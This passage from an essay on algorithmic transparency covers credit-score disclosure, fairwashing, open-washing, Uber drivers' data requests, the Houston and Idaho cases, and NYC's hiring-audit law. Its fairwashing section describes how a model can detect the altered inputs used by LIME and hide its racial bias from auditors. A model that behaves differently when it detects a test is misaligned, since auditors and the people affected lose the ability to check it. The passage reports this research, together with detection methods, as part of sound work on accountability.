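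When they wrote, lawyers were still arguing about whether European law gave people a right to an explanation. The CJEU has since largely settled that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which entitles people to an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach its result. So it now matters more whether people can use the explanation.

An explanation of one decision can't reveal a pattern. In a 2013 study that Edwards and Veale discuss, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney looked at the advertisements Google delivered alongside searches for 2,184 names. On one of two websites, a name associated with black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. Google might have truthfully explained why Sweeney saw a particular advertisement without mentioning race. She found the disparity by comparing many results.

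One person also has little influence over a model. She can ask a company to erase her data, but developers try to build models that don't depend on any single record. Erasing hers would barely change how the model treats people like her, so a whole group would have to act together to make a difference.

Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that apply even if nobody complains, such as certification and the impact assessments that companies must carry out before risky uses of data. The assessments have a weakness too, since companies write their own and European law doesn't require them to publish the results, but a regulator can demand to see them.

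If the claimants in the SCHUFA cases that went back to Dresden win fully on this point, they will get better explanations, but their scores will stay the same unless the explanations reveal a mistake that SCHUFA has to correct.

### The ideal borrower in the FICO score

FICO tells the public roughly how its credit score works. Payment history counts for 35%, the amount owed for 30%, the length of a person's credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each. Hao Wang's *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) argues that this kind of openness is also a way of governing borrowers. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, reconstructs the argument, which goes roughly like this:

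- By publishing what the score rewards, FICO describes an ideal borrower.
- Lenders reward people who resemble the ideal and penalise people who don't, so borrowers try to conform.
- Because the score looks scientific, borrowers come to see its standards as natural and stop asking whether they are arbitrary or unfair.
- The standards serve lenders, who can collect interest from well-disciplined borrowers at little risk.
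- A powerful company that steers people for its own benefit by exploiting their weaknesses is manipulating them.
- So publishing the formula can be a form of manipulation.

People do conform, at least sometimes, like the German consumers who keep a dearer contract to protect their SCHUFA score.

Some of the standards serve lenders more clearly than others. Paying bills on time is good for the lender, but it also saves the borrower late fees. The credit mix supports Wang's argument better, because it rewards people for having several kinds of debt. FICO also can't score anyone who has not had a credit account for at least six months, so someone who has always paid cash and owes nothing has no score, however responsible she may be with money.

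The weakest premise is that disclosure stops people questioning the score. When SCHUFA published its criteria, the consumer in Hesse asked what their flat had to do with finances. People had much less reason to ask that when the formula was secret. This is only one complaint, though, and people who accept the criteria don't write to consumer organisations. A proper test would show the formula to only some borrowers, then ask both groups whether the score is fair.

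The premise is still plausible in other settings. *Algorithmic performance appraisal intensity in hospitals* proposes that clear criteria change how medical staff interpret an appraisal system's control over them, without removing the control. If so, a hospital could make close monitoring more acceptable just by explaining it well.

### Is it manipulation?

Ulrik Franke, a Swedish researcher, replied in 2022 that we can accept Wang's account of where these norms come from without concluding that they are bad. He borrowed a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which an act is in equilibrium if you would want to do it just as much after learning what made you want to do it.

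Suppose you buy something with a credit card because FICO has indicated that a little more debt won't hurt your score. You then learn that a little debt doesn't lower the score because lenders make their money from interest, and you stop using the card, so the purchase was not in equilibrium. But if you pay your card bill on time because doing so raises your score, and then learn that lenders would go bankrupt if nobody paid, you will probably still pay. Franke thinks it is rational to worry about disclosure to the extent that it leads you to do things you would give up once you knew why you did them.

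This test does not detect pressure. The consumers who keep an overpriced contract know exactly why they keep it. Knowing this does not change their choice, so the choice passes the test even though they feel compelled to make it.

Wang answered in 2023 that personal attitudes can't settle the matter, because manipulation is a political problem. People don't have to reflect on every purchase, but a democracy needs citizens who can reflect when they want to. He added that society should reform an unjust system even if the people in it are content, and mentioned accounts of apparently happy slaves in nineteenth-century America. The comparison shows that contentment doesn't prove a system is just, but it counts against credit scoring only if credit scoring is unjust, which Franke had not granted.

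Wang also argued that companies can publish explanations of their algorithms to placate the public and regulators, and so avoid stricter rules. This doesn't require anybody to absorb a norm, so the objections to his original argument don't apply.

Klenk agrees with Wang that transparency can be manipulative but thinks Wang gives the wrong reason. Following norms is an ordinary human capacity, so it isn't a weakness merely because a company benefits from it. Exploiting a weakness isn't always manipulation either, since a manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits a weakness without manipulating the employee. Klenk argues that if a scoring system is unfair, the fault lies in the system and not in the disclosure. He finds it "hardly conceivable" that silence about such a system would be preferable.

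In Klenk's own account, which he calls the indifference view, you manipulate people if you choose your means of influencing them because it works, and not because it will show them reasons relevant to their decision. On this view, an organisation that explains its algorithm in a video is manipulating people if it chose that format to win their favour, but not if it chose it to help them understand, even if the video is identical.

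This describes a good deal of corporate communication, but it would be an awkward test for a regulator. It would count SCHUFA's table of points, which people can use, as manipulative if the company had published it only to placate the courts, but not a useless leaflet whose writers sincerely meant to inform. Klenk accepts this consequence, because his view concerns the influencer's motives. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects to standard accounts of manipulation because nobody can identify the required intention or attitude in many cases of algorithmic curation. He would look instead at the risk to people's autonomy. Klenk suggests, as a practical step, looking at the clearer ways of explaining a system that a company could have used and didn't.

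The dispute has since moved further from credit scores. Franke's *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024) connects Klenk's view with positive liberty, roughly the idea that people are free when they govern themselves by their own reasons. Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers could abuse this idea by claiming to know people's real reasons better than the people themselves did. In *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (2024), Klenk denies that his view is aligned with positive liberty or with the risk people associate with it.

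Much of Wang's argument still holds if we drop the word "manipulation". A published formula changes what people do, and some of those changes help the lender more than the borrower. But people who know a rule and obey it because they need a flat are under pressure, and that pressure comes from the importance of the score. Hiding the rule again would not relieve it, because they would still need a good score and would have to guess how to get one.

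### When a disclosed score is wrong

Klenk's claim that disclosure adds no harm of its own is weaker when a company discloses a person's score. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) tested how people respond to such scores by having 566 people play a game as borrowers. An investor starts with 10 units of money, worth 10 cents each, and can keep them or hand them to the borrower. If the investor hands them over, they triple to 30, and the borrower decides how many to give back.

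A machine-learning model had used survey answers to predict whether each borrower would repay more than 10 units. Borrowers said how much they would repay under each prediction before learning which one applied to them. Some believed the investor had seen the prediction, and others believed the investor had not.

| What the borrower was responding to | Average repayment (units) |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 |
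| Good prediction, seen by the investor | 13.45 |
| Good prediction, not seen by the investor | 13.22 |
| Bad prediction, seen by the investor | 9.13 |
| Bad prediction, not seen by the investor | 10.45 |

Repayments moved towards the prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers took the score as a sign of what other people expected of them. If the investor had trusted a borrower despite a bad prediction, the borrower could also tell himself that the investor expected little back.

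The effect came mainly from wrong predictions. Borrowers identified by a survey question as inclined to repay gave back 9.49 units after a bad prediction, compared with 13.73 without one. Borrowers inclined not to repay gave back 12.46 after a good prediction, compared with 9.41 without one. Correct predictions made no significant difference. As a result, the model's accuracy was 19.4% higher when its predictions were disclosed and the investor had seen them than in the baseline.

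If this happened outside the laboratory, a company that sells scores could disclose bad scores and later collect data that seemed to confirm them, so its error profile would look better than it should. Lenders would be worse off, because some of their good customers would repay less.

The effect may be smaller in real lending. The difference between a good and a bad prediction was worth less than 50 cents, and a real borrower who defaults has far more to lose. The survey question used to classify borrowers as "inclined to repay" correctly predicted behaviour only 63.4% of the time when no score was disclosed. Predictions by human experts also shifted repayments in most of the comparisons, so much of the effect is not specific to algorithms. The borrowers also had little chance to check the score they were given. Seeing its inputs might have helped them recognise a wrong score.

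### Selling the explanation

Companies often say that people would game an algorithm if they knew how it worked. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, point out that some companies sell help with doing so. FICO's consumer service, myFICO, sells a one-off report that a customer can consult for a month. It costs $19.95 with records from one credit bureau, or $59.85 with records from all three large American bureaus. The report shows how each of the five factors affects her score, and a simulator lets her try 24 scenarios, such as applying for a mortgage or asking for a higher credit limit.

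FICO publishes the five general weights for free on its website, but a customer has to pay to see how they apply to her, which is the part she can use.

In 2020 the dating app Tinder announced a service called Concierge, in which its staff would help people improve their profiles. Different users saw different prices, between $20 and $50 a month. Tinder never launched the service in that form, but the announcement shows that the company thought some people would pay for an insider's advice about a ranking whose workings outsiders could only guess.

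Sax and Wang call this business "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". They use "gaming" broadly, for any strategic attempt to get a better outcome than the system's designers intended. Paying bills on time to raise a FICO score makes someone a better credit risk, so it isn't gaming in the narrower sense of getting an undeserved result. Still, a company that sells instructions for raising its score can't easily claim that the score would stop working if the instructions were free.

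Sax and Wang worry most that such a service is worth paying for only while the free information is poor. Suppose a company has a million users and sells a $20 report to 5% of them, for $1 million. If a clear free explanation reduced the share of buyers to 1%, the company would take in only $200,000, losing $800,000 even if the explanation cost nothing to write. It could avoid that loss without deliberately hiding anything, just by neglecting to improve the free page.

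People with bad scores may also be the least able to afford the $59.85. On a dating app, moving one user up moves another down, so people may have to pay just to keep their place.

Sax and Wang identify an incentive but don't show that a company has acted on it. FICO is probably not the best place to look for an example, since many American lenders now show customers their FICO scores for free through a programme FICO set up. That limits what FICO can charge for the score alone more than what it can charge for the personal advice.

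### Explanations that make a biased model look fair

A disclosure can also be wrong about the model. Many models are too complicated to explain directly, so their owners use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. This explanation may be a short list of rules that gives the same answers as the model most of the time. Because the rules only approximate the model, they can give different answers in the cases that matter most.

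Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. To explain the model, the lender publishes rules that approve 250 of each. The rules have to disagree with the model about only 50 men and 50 women, so the lender can truthfully say that its explanation matches the model in 90% of cases. Anyone who reads the explanation will find no gap between the approval rates for men and women.

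The trick is easier when the disadvantaged group is small. If 900 applicants are men and 100 are women, and the approval rates stay at 60% and 40%, the rules have to change the result for only 20 women, so they match the model for 98% of applicants.

Ulrich Aïvodji and his co-authors named this practice "fairwashing" in 2019. They wrote a program that searches for short lists of rules that closely imitate an unfair model while treating groups more equally. It found such lists for models trained on data about income and reoffending.

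*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and others, shows that a model can be built to deceive a method used to explain it. LIME explains a decision by altering the details of a case many times and recording how the model's answer changes. Many of the altered cases look unlike any real person, so a model can learn to recognise them. Slack and his co-authors built one that judged real defendants entirely by race but switched to an irrelevant feature when it detected an altered case. Volkswagen had similarly fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions when it detected a test.

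The researchers tested this on the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, using a model that discriminated by race, and on those of 1,000 German loan applicants, using one that discriminated by sex. LIME readily identified race as the main factor in the undisguised racist model, but when the researchers disguised the model, LIME almost always identified the irrelevant feature instead. SHAP, a related method, was harder to fool.

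Misleading explanations can also persuade experts. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed people with knowledge of law and criminal justice different explanations of a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender. Some explanations left out race and gender and mentioned correlated features instead. These explanations increased participants' trust in the model almost tenfold, although the model was the same.

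Later work has made fairwashing easier to detect. Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja found in 2021 that more realistic altered cases make it harder for a model to detect when it is being tested. In *Washing the Unwashable* (2022), Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and his co-authors compared how an explanation departs from its model in each group. In the lender's case, every mistake the explanation makes about a man turns an approval into a refusal, and every mistake about a woman does the reverse. The mistakes in an honest simplification seldom follow such a pattern. The difference between groups was much larger for fairwashed explanations than for honest ones, even when whoever produced them knew about the detector. The researchers also proved that fairwashing is hard to rule out altogether, because the model's own unfairness makes room for it.

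The detector needs the model's real decisions for each group. Anyone who has those can find the gap without the explanation, by counting that the lender approves 300 men and 200 women. A post-hoc explanation may still help find the cause, but it is poor evidence that a model is fair.

There seems to be no documented case of a company fairwashing a model on purpose. An honest company could come close to it by accident if it tried several explanation methods and published the explanation that looked best. These methods often disagree, and data scientists have no settled way of choosing between them.

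### Partly open models and ranking code

Some companies release part of a system and call the whole system open. In *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that openness can bring benefits, since outsiders can inspect, reuse and adapt what a company releases. But they argue that openness doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI, because developing a large model also takes data, labour and computing power that few companies have.

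Meta released its Llama models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the models, but can't learn from the weights what data Meta used. The licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission to use the models.

Openness of this kind can benefit a company commercially and legally. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in April 2023 that releasing PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI models, had been valuable because the best outside developers now used the same tools as Meta's own staff. The EU's AI Act exempts the providers of some openly licensed models from part of its paperwork. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and some information about its design and use, but it needs to publish only a summary of the training data.

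On March 31, 2023, Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chooses which posts people see. The system predicted how a user would react to a post, gave each possible reaction a number of points, and added up the results. A like was worth 0.5 points, and a reply that the post's author then responded to was worth 75. Readers also found labels that marked whether an author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. The company removed the labels and said it had used them only to collect statistics.

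Twitter had left out the data and the trained models, so nobody could run the system to see what it promoted. Outsiders couldn't easily test it through the site either, because the company was ending the free data access researchers relied on. Large-scale access reportedly cost at least $42,000 a month. In January 2026 X published the code of a newer system, built around a Grok-derived model. The code as first released showed that the system still adds up predicted reactions, but not how many points it assigns to each.

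The European Commission had fined X €120 million the month before, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Researchers would have learned more from that data than from the code about which posts X promotes. Granting access would also have been riskier for X, since the researchers would have chosen what to look for.

### Disclosure in place of limits

In *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021), the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute argues that technology companies promote transparency because it keeps attention on procedure and away from their power and how they use it. A company can meet a duty to disclose by describing its conduct, without making the changes that a limit on that conduct would require.

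American credit law offers some support for the idea that disclosure can serve the company that discloses. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 makes lenders state the cost of a loan in a standard form, but it doesn't cap the interest rate. Jason Jia-Xi Wu argues that free markets and consumer autonomy have guided consumer finance law for decades. Under that approach, a borrower who knows the price and signs anyway has only herself to blame, even if every lender she could find charged the same. Wu proposes collective rights over data as part of the remedy.

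But the disclosure rule didn't remove the limits on interest. Many states had caps, which lost much of their force after the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a national bank could charge customers in other states the rate its home state allowed. Limits remained politically possible after the disclosure rule, since Congress capped interest on most loans to members of the armed forces at 36% in 2006.

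The evidence for Zalnieriute's charge is stronger when a company supports disclosure while others want a ban. In 2020 Washington State passed a law on government use of facial recognition that requires agencies to publish reports about their systems before using them. Its sponsor in the state senate worked for Microsoft, which welcomed the law, while the American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium. The law also requires a warrant for most ongoing surveillance, so it limits conduct too, though much less than a moratorium would have.

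California passed a disclosure law after an attempt to set limits had failed. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Companies clearly found the second bill easier to accept, and Anthropic endorsed it. But SB 53 can't have displaced SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, and without SB 53 California would probably have had neither law.

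Disclosure and limits can also work together. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate and requires them to tell rejected applicants why. These reasons make the ban easier to enforce and would be much less useful without it.

Defenders of partial disclosure can reply that it is usually better than nothing. The code Twitter released was incomplete, but it showed how much more the company valued replies than likes, and critics could argue about that. Klenk also doubts that silence could be better than information. The reply is a good one when the company would otherwise disclose nothing, as may have been the case at Twitter.

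The argument that some disclosure is better than none is weaker when the disclosure is misleading. The lender's customers would be better off with no explanation than with rules that conceal the gap between men and women, because they would at least know that they hadn't checked. The argument also fails if lawmakers would otherwise have passed something stronger, though that is hard to prove in a particular case.

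A legislature can reduce the second risk by setting the consequences of a bad disclosure in advance, as Cofone and Strandburg's staged scheme does. X faced no such consequences when it published its ranking code, so it could release the points for each reaction in 2023, leave them out in 2026, and call the system open both times.

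## When disclosure has helped the people affected

Sometimes the owner of an algorithm does pay a price for what outsiders learn about it, and defenders of disclosure build their case on those occasions. They describe a chain of causes:

- information about a system reaches somebody outside the organisation that owns it;
- that person or group can understand it;
- they have a reason to act on it;
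- they have the power to impose a cost on the owner;
- the owner changes the system, or how it uses the system, to avoid that cost.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe a similar sequence in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book about public disclosure rules of all kinds.

Disclosure helps only if all five steps happen. If each happened 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five would happen about one time in six. So critics such as Ananny and Crawford can be right about the many ways disclosure fails, even though it has sometimes succeeded. But the steps often aren't independent. A trade union can hire someone to read the data, has members who care about the result, and can go to court, so it supplies three of the steps at once.

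### Borrowers who looked at their scores

In June 2015 the American student-loan company Sallie Mae began showing customers their FICO scores on its website, each with two brief reasons for it, such as a short credit history or an overdue account. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, used the launch to run an experiment with 406,994 borrowers. Sallie Mae picked about nine in ten of them at random and emailed them every quarter to say that a new score was ready. The others got no emails but could see their scores on the same website.

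After a year, 17.5% of the borrowers who received no emails had a payment at least 30 days late. The rate was 0.7 percentage points lower among borrowers who received emails, and their credit scores had risen by 0.7 points more, on a scale from 300 to 850. These effects are small, but emails cost almost nothing. Across the 326,609 people who received them for the full two years, the first-year difference amounts to roughly 2,300 fewer people with a late payment.

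The effect on people who looked because of the emails seems much larger. About 8 in every 100 borrowers opened the score page only because of the emails. If those 8 account for the whole improvement of 0.7 percentage points, their rate of late payment must have fallen by about 9 percentage points (0.7 divided by 0.08), which matches the estimate by Homonoff and colleagues. This assumes that the emails worked only by getting people to look at their scores, but an email from a lender might also remind somebody to pay a bill. There is some evidence against the reminder theory. Sallie Mae stopped emailing a separate group after three quarters, and a year later its members were doing about as well as people who still got the emails.

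Borrowers seem mainly to have learned about their own credit standing. In a survey, most of those who weren't sent emails could already tell good credit habits from bad ones, and the emails didn't improve that knowledge. The emails did make people less likely to overestimate their own scores. Fewer than one borrower in a hundred answered the survey, so these findings are only suggestive.

The benefit went mostly to borrowers with scores between 600 and 638, whose rate of late payment fell by 3.2 percentage points. People with the lowest scores gained less, perhaps because many of them were already three months behind. By the end of the second year, the effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant, although most of the gain in scores had lasted. Homonoff and colleagues saw only credit records, so they can't rule out that some borrowers paid on time by running down their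 savings.

The experiment supports only part of the chain. Borrowers received information and acted on it, but they changed their own behaviour, which Wang would call conformity, and FICO had no reason to change its score. Both groups could see their scores on a web page and only one group was emailed about it, so the experiment tested the effect of the emails, not of disclosure compared with secrecy. After two years only 19% of the borrowers without emails had looked at their scores, so an owner that puts information online and waits for people to find it may not complete even the first step.

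### Drivers who pooled their data

Uber drivers in Britain used to know how the company worked out their pay. The fare depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based partly on factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers could no longer see what a passenger had paid, and Uber forbade them to ask.

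British and European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, requests this data on behalf of drivers. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) combined Uber's responses for 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical response was 40 to 45 disorganised files, and a driver working alone could have learned little from them. The researchers also held a workshop with 15 drivers to decide what was worth measuring.

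Uber says that its share of fares has stayed roughly the same, and its average share per trip is still 25%, but it now tends to keep a larger share of expensive fares. To take invented figures, if Uber kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip would still be 25%, but it would keep £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, instead of £12.50 under the old rule. In the drivers' data, Uber kept £8.47, before its other costs, for each hour a driver spent on trips in the two years to February 2022, and £11.70 after dynamic pricing.

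Drivers' hourly pay, by contrast, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 in the year after the change, counting time spent waiting for jobs and adjusting for inflation, but before fuel and insurance. Of the 114 drivers with records for the years before and after, 93 earned less per hour and the other 21 earned more. Pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model trained on earlier trips was useless for predicting pay in 2023, but one trained on 2023 trips did well on 2024, so drivers may in time work out the new pattern.

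These drivers volunteered, and people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer. They are also a small share of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. Binns and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of other changes, such as the number of new drivers. The finding about Uber's share is firmer because it comes from how Uber divided each fare.

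The OpenSCHUFA campaign had collected volunteers' data in much the same way and failed to recover SCHUFA's formula. The Uber researchers did better partly because they wanted to know how the system affected people's pay, which didn't require a formula. The average driver could also supply records of nearly 6,000 trips, while a German consumer had only a few scores.

### What the Dutch courts added

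Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so drivers from London took their demands for data to the courts there. In 2021 a district court rejected Uber's argument that the drivers were abusing their rights by seeking data for collective bargaining. The drivers' groups were still unhappy with the ruling, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. They said the court expected drivers to show that an automated system had made a decision about them before they could demand to know how it worked.

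The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave the drivers much more in April 2023, in three cases against Uber and its rival Ola. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings by Metikoš (2023), the companies had to disclose the factors behind an automated decision and, in aggregate form, their weights. A driver had to be able to understand the reasons. The court held that trade secrecy, which the companies had invoked, could not justify withholding everything when they could disclose part. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court also dismissed Uber's claim that people had reviewed its decisions to remove drivers, finding that the reviews were only "a symbolic act".

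The file format may have mattered as much. Uber had sent some of the data as PDFs, which the court ruled were not machine-readable, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Data on thousands of trips is hard to combine from PDFs. The responses in the British study all arrived after this ruling, from October 2023 onwards. But Binns and colleagues say that such requests still often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

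Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A company can avoid giving an explanation by having a person make the final decision, even if that decision is based mostly on an algorithm's output.

Uber still did not give the explanation the court had ordered. In October 2023 a judge found that Uber had told two dismissed drivers about the human review, which the higher court had already discounted, but nothing about the automated part. Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, rising by €4,000 a day. The judge suspected that Uber might be withholding information to avoid revealing its "business and revenue model", according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union behind the case. At that rate, withholding the explanation would cost about €1.5 million a year, and a company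 of Uber's size might well prefer to pay that than disclose the information.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts without any human involvement in the decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber says it will appeal. It also says that its policies now include human review and that it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). If that is right, Uber has changed how it deactivates drivers. But the drivers didn't need an algorithm disclosed to them to know they had lost their accounts, and the regulator could investigate with its own powers, so the fine is better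 evidence for the value of enforcement than for the value of giving data to drivers.

The pooled data bears more directly on pay, where disclosure has not yet led to a full remedy. Around the end of 2024 Uber began showing drivers its average share of fares for each week, though not for each trip. In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange sent Uber a letter formally demanding that it stop using dynamic pay, as described in ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). The organisation has since brought a claim in Amsterdam relating to about 241,000 drivers. Uber rejects the allegations and denies that it adjusts offers to an individual driver's behaviour, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The British study can't settle whether it does, because Uber's share could vary from trip to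 trip for reasons unrelated to the driver.

### Teachers in Houston, disabled people in Idaho

Houston's teachers won their case without seeing the formula used to score them. The school district had used EVAAS scores to decide which teachers to fire, and SAS, the company that calculated the scores, kept its method secret even from the district. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss their claim that the district's use of the scores violated due process.

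The evidence that persuaded Smith was mostly about the secrecy. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that no teacher could reproduce her own. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district also said it would not correct a single teacher's score after finding a mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score. Smith concluded that a teacher who wanted to verify her own score would need the data behind every teacher's score.

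The district replied that it gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the pupils whose results counted towards their scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument against Eric Loomis, reasoning that he could check the inputs, but Smith rejected it. He relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An explanation of how the laboratory worked had not been enough in that case, and Smith applied the same reasoning to the teachers. He didn't order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

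The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, and to set up a panel that included teachers to discuss appraisals, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the AFT, the national teachers' union. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district had already ended its contract with the vendor in 2016. So the ruling did not cause Houston to abandon EVAAS, though the pending suit may have contributed. The settlement made it hard to bring such scores back. Smith rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, and nobody established how many scores were wrong.

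In 2011 Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. When they asked why, officials said the method was a trade secret. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court made the state hand over its formula, which let experts see how the state had built it. According to the ACLU's 2017 account of the case, officials had meant to derive the formula from past records but had discarded about two-thirds of them because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. In 2016 a federal judge held that the resulting budgets were arbitrary and violated due process. Under a settlement covering about 4,000 people, the state agreed to develop a new method.

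Disclosure helped the Idaho plaintiffs because they had lost money they needed for care, their experts could read the formula, and a judge could stop the state from using it. The Houston case shows that a court can sometimes make up for a lack of disclosure by treating the secrecy itself as the wrong. But both cases depended on a constitutional duty that binds only public bodies, so an American refused a loan by a private bank could not have used either argument.

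### The companies that an audit named

Outsiders can sometimes produce the information themselves. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and found that the programs did worst on darker-skinned women. They named the companies. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

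| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. They had reason to hurry because the results drew wide press coverage and their customers could switch to a competitor. The unnamed companies were still making about as many mistakes as the named companies had made before their new releases.

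The comparison is limited because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit. They may have been improving too, from a worse start. The second audit also used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its system to pictures of that kind. Still, it is unlikely that all three named companies were about to fix the same fault anyway, and Microsoft's error rate fell by more than 90%.

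The audit tested products from 2018, which their makers have since replaced or withdrawn. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering software that guesses people's sex from their faces. The audit's method also has limited use, because it depends on being able to send photographs to a program and compare its answers with the truth. Researchers can't test a credit score this way, since no outsider can submit invented borrowers to SCHUFA and see whether they repay.

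### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and disclose the tool's use to candidates.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race or ethnicity. If it advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would score close to 1, so the ratio does not show what errors a tool makes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide much of how to gain access to the system and interpret the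 evidence.

Employers published very little information under the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and his co-authors, 155 students examined the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The first step failed because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or overrides a conclusion that someone reached in another way. An employer can say that its recruiters weigh the score along with everything else, and post nothing. Wright and his co-authors coined the term "null compliance" for the result. If an employer's website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether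 the employer uses no such tool, uses one that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law.

Employers also had a reason not to post their audits. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have posted them. The law doesn't oblige an employer to stop using a tool with a bad ratio, but a rejected candidate could cite the figure in a discrimination suit. Unless somebody is checking for violations, a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation is a weak threat compared with that risk, even though violations can accumulate daily.

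In a December 2025 review, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. It had relied largely on complaints, and it received two in about two years.

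In *Transparent to Whom?* (2019), Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people who are able and willing to question what they see. Job applicants are badly placed to be that audience, which makes two complaints from a city of more than eight million people less surprising. Someone applying for fifty jobs has little time to look for an audit of each employer's tool, and she can't learn from an impact ratio why she was rejected. Even if she knows about the tool, she may not want to antagonise an employer she hopes to work for. Houston's teachers, by contrast, had a union with more than 6,000 members, and Uber's drivers had an organisation that could request the data and find researchers to analyse it.

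New York could have written the law for that kind of audience by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, all in one public register. Unions, journalists and researchers could then have compared employers without searching hundreds of websites. An employer that filed nothing would clearly have broken the law, and the city's inspectors could have checked whether the signed statements were true.

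## Checking a secret model without publishing it

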